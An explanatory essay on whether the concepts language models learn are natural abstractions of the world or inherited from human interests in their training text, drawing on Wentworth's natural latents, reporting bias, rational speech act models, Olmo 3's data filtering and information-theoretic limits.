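# Human-written text and the concepts that language models learn from it

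## Natural abstractions and the argument from human authorship

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large amount of existing text, such as books, news, encyclopaedias, manuals and forum arguments, most of it written by people. Researchers often find patterns inside these models that correspond to concepts people already have, and they disagree about why. The structure of the world may lead any capable learner to certain concepts. Or the models may have learned human concepts because their training text is full of what humans care about, which made it very unlikely that they would learn any others.

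The first explanation is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want). The second is the argument from human authorship, which has no standard statement, though several people have come close to making it.

### How a language model learns

Language models learn by next-token prediction. A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one. During training, the model is given a passage from its corpus (the body of text it learns from) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many repetitions, a model given "she took the kettle off the stove and the water was still" assigns a high probability to "hot"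 and almost none to "purple".

After training a model on a corpus of human-written text, developers add other kinds of training. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* mentions fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the model. These stages deliberately bring in human preferences, but the argument from human authorship concerns the earlier training on the corpus, when nobody set out to teach the model any preferences.

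Prediction alone does not separate models from people. On the level where a language model predicts tokens, as the same essay points out, a person also predicts: the brain is forever guessing its next piece of sense data. What differs is the stream. Statisticians call the variables that a learner sees its observables, and a text model's observables are sentences about kettles, never kettles. (Many current systems take in images and sound as well. The argument applies to whatever they learn from text.)

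A model's representation of an input is the internal activity that encodes it. Researchers look in this activity for directions or clusters that correspond to a concept, such as a direction with texts about hot things at one end and texts about cold things at the other. Models also arrange colour words much as human perception arranges colours, even though the models cannot see.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

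An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps some information and discards the rest. For example, a litre of air in a sealed jar contains more than ten thousand billion billion molecules, and a full description would list where each one is and how fast it is moving. But the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas are enough to predict how hard the air will push on the lid.

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, his original statement of the idea, Wentworth proposes that for most systems the information relevant "far away" is much smaller than the system itself, that these small summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn roughly the same ones. Little information stays relevant far away because noise wipes most of it out. In a jar of gas, collisions scramble the motion of any particular molecule almost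 at once, while the overall warmth of the gas still affects a hand on the glass. People invented the word "temperature" and the thermometer, but Wentworth claims they did not invent the summary in the same sense, because temperature was already a good summary of the gas.

On episode 15 of the podcast AXRP, Wentworth applied the same idea to a water bottle. It contains roughly a mole of particles, yet six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. He also said he had theorems for worlds where, as in ours, things directly affect only their neighbours. The host, Daniel Filan, asked which minds the hypothesis covers and how many count as "a lot". Wentworth answered that the mathematics did not yet address the question. This is a large gap here, because the argument from human authorship is mostly an objection to the claim that the hypothesis covers minds with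 quite different interests.

In *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's programme, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan separate the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from a particular mathematical description of those abstractions. This distinction helps because minds might converge even if the description turned out to be wrong.

The current version of the description uses latent variables, which are unobserved quantities included in a model to explain patterns in the observations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) call a latent variable natural if it has two properties, mediation and redundancy. Their standard example is again a gas, with two chunks far apart in a container that has settled to an even temperature. The temperature satisfies mediation because, once it is known, the exact state of the molecules in one chunk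 gives no further information about the molecules in the other. It satisfies redundancy because either chunk alone is enough to work out the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell prove that natural latents translate from one agent's model into another's, under conditions that include both agents making the same predictions about the same observables.

The natural abstraction hypothesis matters a great deal for alignment. If it holds, researchers can expect to find familiar concepts inside a neural network once they know how to look, and they could specify what people want using concepts the network already has. Wentworth remarks that he cares about everyday things such as his trousers, windows and trees, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields.

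### The evidence in dispute

Theorems about natural latents cannot show that real minds converge, so Wentworth and Lorell cite observations of humans and AI systems. Their evidence for convergence between humans is that language works at all and that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. For convergence between humans and AI, they point out that neural networks "seem to contain huge amounts of human-interpretable structure", including apparent representations of human concepts. For convergence between AI systems, they cite engineers' success in grafting parts of one network onto another and in merging networks, which would be surprising if each network encoded information in its own way. They conclude that minds converge by default, at least to a large extent.

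A calculation Wentworth gave on AXRP strengthens the point about babies. There are about two to the power of two to the power of a million possible rules for sorting one-megabyte images into "apple" and "not apple". A learner that began with no idea which rules were likely would need an impossible number of examples, but a baby needs only one or two. Babies must therefore have narrowed down the possible rules before they learn the word, and natural abstractions would explain how. But babies also have much the same eyes, hands and appetites as the adults who teach them, so being human could also explain their head start.

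A language model does not learn the concept of temperature independently of people, because it was trained on many descriptions of ovens, fevers, thermostats and the weather, written by people who needed to keep warm. A neural network that formed the concept without such text would seem to provide independent evidence that temperature is a natural abstraction, since it shares neither a body nor an evolutionary history with people. Babies cannot provide this evidence because they share both.

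### The argument and its two conclusions

Set out in steps, the argument from human authorship runs as follows.

1. Human interests select what goes into text.
2. A model that learns from text inherits that selection in its concepts.
3. Human interests are only one possible set of interests, and another set would have produced other concepts.

The argument can be given a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion, which needs only premises 1 and 2, is that a match between a model's concepts and human ones is poor evidence that those concepts are natural. If a model inherits its authors' selection of concepts, it will resemble them whether or not those concepts are natural. Both sides therefore expect a match, so finding one does little to decide between them.

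Premises 1 and 2 are not enough to establish the strong conclusion that the concepts are goal-relative, meaning that they are worth having only given particular aims, so a mind with other aims would not form them. A child may learn about temperature only because a school board put heat on the syllabus, but anyone who wanted to predict how a gas behaves would still need the concept. How a learner acquired a concept therefore doesn't settle whether learners with other aims would acquire it too. The strong conclusion also requires premise 3, which is a claim about minds that nobody has yet encountered.

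The argument from human authorship is also much more plausible for some concepts than for others. Recipes use "room temperature" to mean around 20°C, which is comfortable for clothed people, but nothing happens to air at that temperature. Creatures most comfortable at 80°C would have no use for this concept unless they dealt with people, but they would still need the concept of temperature to predict how a hot gas would behave. "Room temperature" is therefore a good candidate for a goal-relative concept, unlike temperature, and an argument that covers every concept in a corpus is probably too broad.

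Language models complicate the picture because they learn from people's writing. "Room temperature" helps a model predict recipes, just as temperature helps a physicist predict gases. A text model would learn the concept regardless of what anyone later used the model for. Human concerns are part of the structure of its environment, so a concept can help it predict what it observes without being useful for every aim in the physical world.

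How much premise 3 would matter if it were true depends on how other minds' concepts differ from ours. Minds with other interests might lack some human concepts, as people with no interest in sailing lack most of the words for rope. Such gaps would not make translation hard, since either side could learn the concepts it was missing. Rival concepts would, for example if other minds described the same jar of gas by a quantity that grouped its states differently than temperature does. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* believes that abstractions are useful, but takes competing scientific schools as a sign that they aren't unique. The commenter is still optimistic, because an AI might have enough useful abstractions to include the human ones.

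### Language models in Plato's cave

Writers on this subject often use Plato's allegory of the cave, in which chained prisoners see only the shadows that objects outside cast on a wall. In one version, humans are the prisoners, and GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, is blind and sits in a second, deeper cave. It hears the prisoners talking about the shadows and tries to predict the next syllable.

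The second cave adds difficulties. The prisoners also talk about Middle Earth, and they can distinguish this from talk about the outside world because no one ever sees a dragon's shadow. GPT has no shadows to check against. It must also work out from the words alone who is speaking and in what setting, and it may well learn the speakers' habits more easily than the world outside, since the words come directly from the speakers. All this supports premise 1 and makes premise 2 more plausible, but it doesn't support premise 3. If anything, it shows that GPT can learn a lot about the outside world, because a model of that world helps to predict conversations about it. Later systems may also leave the deeper cave by seeing the shadows for themselves or acting on the objects that cast them.

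*Beyond Language Modeling*, a paper by researchers at Meta and New York University, uses the same image. According to The Decoder, it describes text as a lossy compression of reality, and language models as having learned to describe shadows without seeing the objects. Lossy compression permanently discards information. The premise that text loses information is weaker than the one about human interests, because compression can discard detail without favouring anyone.

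In his essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Sergey Levine, who works on robot learning at Berkeley, argues that language models got their abilities by observing human minds and copying them, in an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". One might instead infer that minds learn by an algorithm similar to the models', since that algorithm is simple and the models do many of the things that minds do. Scientists tend to reason this way, taking a theory to be right when it is simple and predicts well, as Hooke's law does for springs. Levine thinks models that learn to predict video had not matched the results of language models because the language models could copy some human mental representations without having to discover them.

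That is a strong form of premise 2. But Levine is criticizing the inference from language models to how people learn, and the essay's case does not depend on human concepts being arbitrary. If human concepts describe the world well, a model that copies them has concepts that describe it well too. The comparison with video is also only suggestive, because video differs from text in many ways besides authorship.

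Levine himself described one such difference on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025. A camera pointed out of a window, he said, records clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. Anyone who tried to predict all of it could spend decades on the water molecules and ice particles and never get to the pedestrians. Text has "already been abstracted into those bits that we as humans care about", and he considered its representations good for that reason.

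He then made a point closer to premise 3, that a robot's job determines what it should look for. Someone who watches a year of assorted sport and only then learns that they will be playing tennis has wasted much of the year, because they didn't know what to study. Psychologists have found that people can miss things in plain view when those things are irrelevant to their task. This is good evidence that aims govern attention, but it is a further step to claim that they also govern which concepts a mind has available. For example, a tennis player who ignores the temperature of the air in the ball does not thereby form a rival to the concept of temperature.

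Alison Gopnik, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans hold a related view. They regard language models as cultural and social technologies, not as intelligent, autonomous agents. Farrell returns to their case in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, published in Programmable Mutter. If they are right, it would be natural to look for the source of a model's concepts in the culture that produced its corpus, though that would still leave open where the culture got those concepts.

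### Whether interests follow the world

Someone can accept premises 1 and 2 and use them to argue for the opposite conclusion. The structure of the world may be one of the causes of human interests. On this view, people write about temperature because it is worth knowing about, and a corpus that reflects their interests also reflects the world, though indirectly.

On the AXRP podcast, Wentworth gave a reason to expect this. He suggested that the agents that matter to us mostly act on things at a distance, and that only a little information about any part of the world carries that far. An agent can influence distant things only through that information, so that information is also what it will come to care about. For example, a cook across the kitchen from a pan of soup can't steer the individual molecules but can turn the heat up or down. Any other creature would be in the same position,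 whatever it wanted the soup for.

Others have expressed the general idea using Plato's original cave. Quanta Magazine reports on the Platonic representation hypothesis, a proposal by a team at MIT that very different AI models are beginning to converge on a shared representation of the world behind their data. In this version, the models are the prisoners, and text and images are two sets of shadows of the same objects. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* traces the notion that language mirrors the structure of reality to Plato, Wittgenstein, Foucault and Eco. The two versions of the allegory differ in what they place between the model and the world, which is a stream of data in the MIT version and a group of people with their own thoughts in the two-cave version.

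Wentworth's reasoning works well for the cook, but it does not cover everything that people write about. He allows that social pressure pushes some words to be bad abstractions, and suggests looking for them in politics. He also accepts that the information that reaches an observer can depend on direction. Filan imagined a house with two antennas, one beaming out *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everybody inside, and Wentworth agreed that listeners on different sides of the house would find different abstractions. So even on his account, a mind's position affects which concepts it has reason to form, and its aims may well affect its position.

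A model that learns from human writing will end up with a concept of temperature whether human interests follow the structure of the world or human bodies and habits, since human bodies are sensitive to cold. The presence of that concept therefore doesn't help decide between the two explanations. Cases like "room temperature" are more informative, because the distinction people write about doesn't match a distinction in how a gas behaves.

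## How human interests enter a corpus

The first premise of the argument from human authorship is that people select what goes into text according to their interests, and that they do so at several stages. Suppose a woman walks through a wood for an hour and then posts three lines on a walkers' website: it was muddy, she saw a deer, and the footbridge over the stream is out. Before a language model can learn anything from her walk, she has to notice things, find words for them and think them worth mentioning. Other people then have to publish her post, keep it and choose it for a training set.

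### What the walker notices

A person walking through a wood misses some of it because human senses are limited. She can't see ultraviolet light or hear most bat calls, whatever her interests. Much more is lost after it reaches her senses. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects estimates of how much information people take in and give out, measured in bits (one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers). Zheng and Meister estimate that sensory input is near a billion bits per second and behaviour near ten. Speech carries about 39 bits per second. At these rates, an hour's walk delivers more than three trillion bits, and a five-minute description of it carries about 12,000.

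Researchers dispute the figure of ten, which is also narrower than it seems. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. In typing, that includes which key someone presses but not how hard they press it. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the wood the walker's brain processes. But the gap between the senses and speech is so wide that the walker must leave nearly everything in the wood unreported.

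It is less clear what determines which things people notice. Plants make up more than 80% of the world's biomass, according to *At the roots of Plant Awareness Disparity (PAD)* (2026), yet people often overlook them. *Overcoming plant blindness in science, education, and society* suggests that the brain filters visual information according to a person's goals, experience and biological needs. *Vehicle avoidance* (Kioka and Tobita, 2025) reviews experiments in which people noticed changes to animals sooner than changes to plants and later remembered more animals than plants.

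Their own results were different. In their first experiment, 74 people saw pairs of line drawings and pressed a key when a mark replaced one of them. They took about 462 milliseconds when the mark replaced a bird or a fruit, and about 472 when it replaced a vehicle. Hagen and Laeng (2016), in *The Change Detection Advantage for Animals*, had already edited photographs from the original studies, replacing the animals with manufactured objects in exactly the same positions. The detection advantage moved to the objects, which suggests that the surrounding scene had produced it. In an experiment reported in *Animate monitoring is not uniform*, people found mammals faster than other animals, but found other animals no faster than inanimate things.

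The evidence for a built-in preference for animals over plants is mixed, and a drawing of a fruit is a poor substitute for dense foliage. The walker's purpose is a safer explanation of what she notices. A forester on the same path would look at the trunks, and someone gathering mushrooms would look at the ground.

### What she has words for

If the walker knows the words "beech" and "hornbeam", she can record each kind of tree she passed in a single word. If she doesn't, she will probably write "trees" and leave out a difference she may well have seen. People usually can describe things they have no word for, and she could describe the bark and the leaves, but that would take time she could have spent writing about the deer.

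No language seems to offer a way around this limit. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives a rate of 39 bits per second across 17 languages, because faster-spoken languages carry less information per syllable. But a language can make some things easier to say than others. Which things are easier depends mostly on the interests of earlier speakers, who coined words for what they had reason to discuss, although how closely vocabularies follow human needs is disputed.

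### What people think worth saying

The walker took perhaps a thousand breaths in the wood, and her post mentions none of them. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call this kind of mismatch reporting bias, the difference between how often things happen or are true and how often people write about them. Researchers at the time were trying to collect general knowledge by counting statements in text, and they often assumed that frequent statements describe what is true or typical. Gordon and Van Durme challenged this assumption by looking at things whose real frequency is roughly known.

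Their main source was Google's phrase counts for about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. For body parts, they counted phrases such as "my head" and "her spleen". Nearly everyone has a head and a gallbladder, but heads came up 18.9 million times and gallbladders 17,419 times, a ratio of more than a thousand to one.

The counts for actions were just as lopsided. "Murdered" occurred about 2.84 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times. "Was late" occurred 369,000 times and "was on time" only 24,000. "Inhaled" outnumbered "exhaled" by nearly six to one, a ratio that no pair of lungs could keep up. (People also inhale smoke and, figuratively, their dinner. These are counts of words, and some of the murders are certainly fictional.)

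For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could compare counts from the text with official United States figures for 2006. The last column below gives the ratio of the two.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

In the last column, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. Some of that difference is reasonable, since one plane crash can kill hundreds of people. The column does not give reporting rates, because the mentions cover crashes from any year and country. A reporting rate is the probability that a writer mentions a fact, given that it holds and the writer could mention it.

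Gordon and Van Durme also used a program called Knext, which parses sentences and turns them into general claims. From a collection of books, news, encyclopaedia articles and blogs, it had extracted almost a million claims that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 that a person may have a spleen. Knext reversed the order of murder and breathing, however, with about 17,000 claims for murder and 41,000 for breathing. One reason is that it discarded claims about murder that lacked a victim, so the software used to process text can evidently also affect how often a claim appears.

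These examples show that the bias exists and is enormous in places, but they don't measure its overall size. Measuring that would require knowing how often everything people write about actually occurs. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that people who write image captions also leave out whole types of information.

### Grice's maxims

Gordon and Van Durme trace reporting bias to two habits. People try to tell others things they don't already know and things that will interest them.

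The philosopher Paul Grice thought of conversation as a cooperative activity with rules. The first habit follows from his maxim of quantity, which is to say as much as the exchange requires and no more. Rudinger (2017), in *Bias in Text*, illustrates it with the question "What are you doing?" The reply "Breathing, and occasionally blinking" is true but gives too little information, while a reply that you are reading a paper for class, which is on recycled paper and badly stapled, gives too much. The second habit is close to Grice's maxim of relation, which is to be relevant.

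The two maxims give different amounts of support to the argument from human authorship. Quantity explains why people mention that a pencil is blue but seldom that it is yellow, and that a man has one leg but not that he has two. Any writer, human or not, would leave out what its audience already knew, whatever the writer cared about. Human nature affects these omissions only because the audience is human. Nobody needs to tell readers who breathe that a walker was breathing. People also reveal some of the facts they usually leave out, as when someone complains that both their legs hurt.

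People's interests affect what they consider relevant enough to report. A scratch on someone's left arm may be rarer than a pregnancy, and so more informative to mention, but hardly anyone mentions it. Reports of a forest fire give the number of people killed but usually not the number of chipmunks, although readers could have guessed neither. People also mention some things that are unsurprising. "Brown hair" occurred 595,000 times in the web text and "red hair" 383,000 times, although red hair was mentioned far more often relative to how common it is. Interests also differ between writers. Gordon and Van Durme expect sports pages to over-report matches and a financial newspaper to over-report something else.

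### The rational speech act model

Researchers who study how people choose their words have a mathematical model of a cooperative speaker, the rational speech act model. In the version that Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, present, the speaker knows the state of the world, w, and chooses an utterance, u, with probability

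S(u | w) ∝ exp[β · U(u, w)]

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". U is the usefulness of the utterance, and β governs how reliably the speaker picks the most useful one. With β at zero the speaker picks at random among true utterances, and as β grows without limit the speaker always picks the best, as *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) explains. In the basic model, usefulness depends only on what the listener comes to believe:

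U(u, w) = log L(w | u)

Here L(w | u) is the probability that the listener gives to the true state w after hearing the utterance u. The listener starts from prior expectations, rules out every state in which the utterance would be false, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to one.

Suppose the walker meets a friend coming the other way. The footbridge is either out or sound, and the hill either has a cloud over it or doesn't. The friend thinks all four combinations are equally likely. In fact, the bridge is out and there is a cloud. The walker can say "the bridge is out", "there's a cloud over the hill" or "I'm breathing". Either of the first two remarks rules out two of the four combinations, which raises the friend's probability for the true one from 1/4 to 1/2. "I'm breathing" rules out none and leaves it at 1/4. With β set to 3, the remarks get weights of (1/2)³,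 (1/2)³ and (1/4)³, so the walker mentions the bridge 47% of the time, the cloud 47% and her breathing 6%.

The basic model therefore covers quantity but gives the walker no reason to prefer the bridge to the cloud. Sumers and colleagues make the same criticism using the example of a friend about to step into a busy street. A speaker who only wanted to be informative would have no more reason to mention an oncoming car than a passing cloud.

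One remedy is to add a question that the listener cares about, which linguists call the question under discussion. The question, q, sorts the possible states into groups that share an answer. The speaker then tries to lead the listener to the right group, and no longer cares about differences within it:

U(u, w, q) = log Σ L(w′ | u), summed over all states w′ with the same answer to q as w

For the walker and her friend, the probabilities become:

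| Remark | No question | "Can I cross the stream?" | "Is the sky clear?" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "The bridge is out" | 47% | 80% | 10% |
| "There's a cloud over the hill" | 47% | 10% | 80% |
| "I'm breathing" | 6% | 10% | 10% |

The wood, the walker and the available remarks are the same in every column. Only the question differs, and human interests enter the model through it. For a friend who wants to cross the stream, a remark about the cloud is no more useful than one about the walker's breathing.

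Sumers and colleagues go a step further and replace the question with a decision that the listener faces:

U(u, w) = Σ π(a | u) · R(a, w), summed over the available actions a

R is the reward that an action would bring in the true state, and π is the probability that the listener takes the action after hearing the utterance. R brings the listener's interests into the formula. In one simulation, the listener had to choose among three objects whose values depended on their shape and colour, and the speaker could tell them the value of one feature. Speakers who cared only about accurate beliefs always told the truth, and their listeners earned 0.54 on average. Speakers who used the formula told the truth only 36% of the time, because exaggeration made the better choice more obvious, and their listeners earned 1.28. When these speakers had to prepare the listener for a wider range of choices,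 they became more truthful. Someone who writes for strangers is in a similar position, since they can't know what each reader will want to do.

The same approach extends to explanations. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), a cooperative speaker answers a "why?" question with whatever will lead the listener to better actions. Speakers can also have aims of their own. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes a version for polite speech, in which someone with an opinion of a haircut balances informing the listener against being polite.

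All these versions are idealised. The speaker chooses among predefined remarks about predefined states of the world, which limits how far the model supports the argument from human authorship. The model can explain why a corpus contains so much about bridges and so little about breathing, but it presupposes the concept of a bridge. It supports premise 1 as a claim about which facts people report, but doesn't explain why they have the concepts they use to report them.

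### From the web to a training set

Most of what people say is never written down, and much of what they write stays private or disappears. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a story about Cyc, a project to build a database of common sense by hand. The system once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people in its database from that time were.

Developers of language models then make their own selections. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process in detail for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, covering 2013 to 2024. Simple rules removed 85% of them. Limits on length removed 40%, and could easily have excluded the walker's three lines. Rules about symbols and letters removed another 22%, and rules against repetition removed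 13%.

Removing duplicates cut the remaining 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and the final mix drew on 3.15 billion, or about 1.2% of the original number. Much less than 99% of the content was lost, since many of the discarded pages were copies. The share that each rule removes depends on the order of the rules, because a page that breaks two rules is counted only under the first one applied. Olmo 3's filter for English came late and removed only 2.4% of the pool. In *FLUX* (2026), which describes the filtering of part of a 2025 crawl, a language filter near the start removed 81% of all the text.

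Ettinger and colleagues used a small program to score the quality of the remaining pages. They trained it to tell good examples from a sample of ordinary web pages. The good examples came from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and from three collections of instructions and conversations, in which chatbots wrote much of the text. In practice, "quality" meant resemblance to a helpful answer. The researchers used the scores to decide which pages to drop and which to repeat. In one of their examples, the bottom 40% of pages on a topic are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times.

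The developers chose the balance of topics by experiment. They trained many small models on different mixtures, tested them on a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and calculated which mixture would score best. The resulting mixture gave much more weight to science, mathematics, technology and software than the web does. Tests that emphasised coding or question-answering led to a different mixture. At this stage, the interests of developers who want a useful assistant shape the corpus through their choice of tests. Oddly, this may make the corpus reflect the structure of the world more closely, since scientific text contains more about how gases behave and less about what to wear on a walk.

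Other developers also trade quality against quantity. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of 245 billion raw pages, with separate quality classifiers for English web pages, science and code, but none for mathematics.

### Text that is not human prose

Filters tend to favour prose. Ettinger and colleagues dropped academic PDFs that were more than 30% tables or 20% numbers, so a long record of rainfall in the wood would probably not have survived. *KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean model, gives a similar rule against pages made up mostly of bullet points, because these are usually lists or menus. Server logs and sensor readings would often break such rules too. Filters like these therefore tend to remove records that nobody composed sentence by sentence, although even those records reflect human choices, such as where to put a rain gauge.

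Computer code, the largest exception, makes up 6.9% of the text in Olmo 3's main stage of training, compared with 76% for general web pages and 14% for academic PDFs. Text from language models is more prominent in a later, much shorter stage, where about 57% of the 100 billion tokens come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. Many of these sources are human material that a model rewrote, such as Reddit discussions turned into multiple-choice questions. All the synthetic text in this stage equals about 1% of the main stage's 5.9 trillion tokens. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also lists synthetic code, reviews and explanations among the sources for that model's 10.6 trillion tokens.

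Model-written text also enters a corpus without anyone choosing it. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for errors in their AI-detection software. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, as measured by links from other sites, and 27.5% on the least central. The overall share had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, which implies that it was roughly 11% when Olmo 3's crawl ended. The share in Olmo 3's web data should be well below that, because most of the crawl is older.

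A page that a model wrote still depends on human interests, because the model learned from people's writing and a person usually asked for the page. If the people who run the walkers' website asked a chatbot for a guide to the wood, the guide would probably mention the footbridge and leave out the breathing.

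## What selective text preserves and what it destroys

The second premise of the argument from human authorship is that a model inherits the selection in its training text. How much of that selection it must inherit is partly a mathematical question, because information theory limits what anyone can learn about the world from a description of it.

### The chain from the world to the model

The walker sees some of the wood, her post describes some of what she saw, and a language model learns from her post. With W for the state of the wood, P for what people know about it, T for the text they write and M for the trained model, the route is

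W → P → T → M

These items form a Markov chain, meaning each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. For example, once people have written the text, a later change to the wood does not affect the model.

H(W) stands for the uncertainty about the wood, in bits, and H(W | T) for the uncertainty that remains, on average, after someone has read the text. The reduction is the mutual information between the wood and the text:

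I(W; T) = H(W) − H(W | T)

According to the data processing inequality, information about the start of a chain can't increase along the way:

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; T) ≤ I(W; P)

The model therefore can't hold more information about the wood than the text does, no matter how large the model is or how long it trains. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) makes a version of this point: "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it".

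Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, turn the inequality into a limit on accuracy. If a question has m possible answers and a description leaves η bits of uncertainty about the right one, any model that works from the description will be wrong with a probability of at least

(η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

Suppose someone asks how many beeches the wood contains. The answer could be anything from 0 to 1,024, and the posts leave six bits of uncertainty about it. Every model that relies on the posts must then be wrong at least half the time. For yes-or-no questions the formula gives no useful limit, because the uncertainty never exceeds one bit. Vandeventer and colleagues, who are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio, use the result to argue for a rival kind of model that learns from numerical records. Their wider claims call for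 some caution, but the bound is standard mathematics.

How much information a description loses depends on the question it is used to answer. Vandeventer and colleagues point out that an insurer's remark that losses developed badly fully answers whether they did, but doesn't help someone who wants the table of claims. They also cite experiments in which people described wines and others tried to match the descriptions to the glasses. On one reading of the results, even experienced tasters often did little better than chance. Vandeventer and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions, but the readers may also have used good descriptions poorly.

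*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) notes that the inequality limits information, not computation, so a longer search or a better representation can still reveal consequences implicit in the data. One walker may write that the footbridge is out, and another that the only other crossing is a ford that floods after rain. A model given both posts can infer that nobody will cross the stream after a storm, even if neither walker knew it. A model can therefore contain more knowledge than any one author of its training text. A model with another source of information, such as a camera in the wood, can also exceed the limit.

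The inequality also doesn't depend on the walker's interests, and would hold just as well if she had chosen her topics by rolling dice. The effect of human selection on a model depends on how the selection alters the text. It can change how often things appear, leave facts out, or merge different things under one word.

### Changed frequencies

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* illustrates reporting bias with the phrase "green banana", which is more common in web text than "yellow banana". The invented figures below show how this can happen even when most bananas are yellow.

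| Colour | Bananas | Reporting rate | Mentions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yellow | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| Green | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

Someone who estimated banana colours from the mentions alone would conclude that 69% of bananas are green, when the true figure is 10%. The number of mentions of each colour is the product of how many bananas have that colour and how often people mention it when they do, and only this product can be observed in the text. People are 20 times as likely to mention a banana's colour when it is green as when it is yellow, so the odds of green to yellow rise from 1:9 among the bananas to 20:9 in the text.

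More text of the same kind would not help, because a million bananas would produce 9,000 mentions of yellow and 20,000 of green, the same proportion as before. A very different mix of bananas could also have produced the original counts. If 3,103 of the 10,000 were yellow and 6,897 green, and people mentioned a banana's colour 2.9% of the time whether it was yellow or green, the text would again contain about 90 mentions of yellow and 200 of green.

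Even knowing about the bananas whose colour nobody gave doesn't help. If the text mentions all 10,000, the reader knows the total, but the two counts can't determine all three unknowns, the share of green bananas and the two reporting rates.

One more piece of information can correct the counts. A reader who learned that people mention a green banana's colour 20% of the time could divide the 200 mentions by 0.2 to get 1,000 green bananas, and infer that the other 9,000 were yellow. A grocer's stock list with the colour of every banana would give the answer directly, as would a plain statement that most bananas in shops are yellow. Other remarks help less directly, such as a complaint that the bananas are *still* green, which implies that the speaker expected them to turn yellow. People do occasionally write such things, and a model that learned how writers choose what to mention could use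 them to correct the counts. For image captions, too, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* found that asking people to state what they usually omit worked better than collecting more captions.

When text mentions things more or less often than they occur, it distorts a model's beliefs more than its concepts. Someone who thinks most bananas are green still has the concepts of green, yellow and banana. But low reporting rates could affect concepts indirectly, because a model with limited capacity gains little from learning a distinction that rarely helps it predict the next word.

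### Missing facts

Suppose the walkers' footbridge is equally likely to be oak or pine, and there are two collections of n posts about the wood. Each post names the correct wood with probability r, whether the bridge is oak or pine, independently of the other posts.

A reader of one collection learns the answer if at least one post gives it. With probability (1 − r)ⁿ, no post does, and the reader still has the full bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore (1 − r)ⁿ bits.

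| Reporting rate, r | Posts in the collection, n | Uncertainty left, in bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 100 | 0.006 |
| One in a million | 4.6 million | 0.01 |
| 0 | Any number | 1 |

A corpus with billions of pages can establish a fact that almost nobody mentions, but more pages don't help if nobody mentions it at all.

In the calculation, a post that mentions neither oak nor pine is uninformative because people mention the two equally often. But people usually mention a broken bridge more often than a sound one. Suppose 5% of posts mention the bridge if it is out, and none do if it is sound. A reader who starts with a 50% probability that the bridge is out and finds no mention of it in 100 posts can lower that probability to about 0.6%.

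Grice's maxims produce two kinds of omission, which differ in how much a reader can recover. The maxim of quantity leads people to omit the obvious. No post says that the walker was breathing, but someone would have written about it if she had stopped, so a reader who knows this can infer that she was breathing. The maxim of relevance can cause a more complete loss. If nobody cares what the bridge is made of, no post will mention it whatever the material is, so the reader can't infer anything from the omission. Text therefore tends to lose a fact most completely when its writers wouldn't have cared about the answer either way, which means that human interests matter more than the number of omissions would suggest.

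Readers may be able to partly infer a fact that nobody mentions. People might never name the timber but often say whether the bridge is slippery, which might let a reader guess the timber correctly 90% of the time. The reader's uncertainty would then fall from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, but more posts about slipping would not reduce it further.

The assumption that posts are independent is much less realistic. If the 100 posts were really ten posts, each copied by ten people, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.60 bits, not 0.006. Olmo 3's developers removed many duplicates, but no filter can make a hundred walkers' posts independent if the walkers all read the same guidebook. If that guidebook names the wrong timber, more posts may only make the reader more confident of the mistake.

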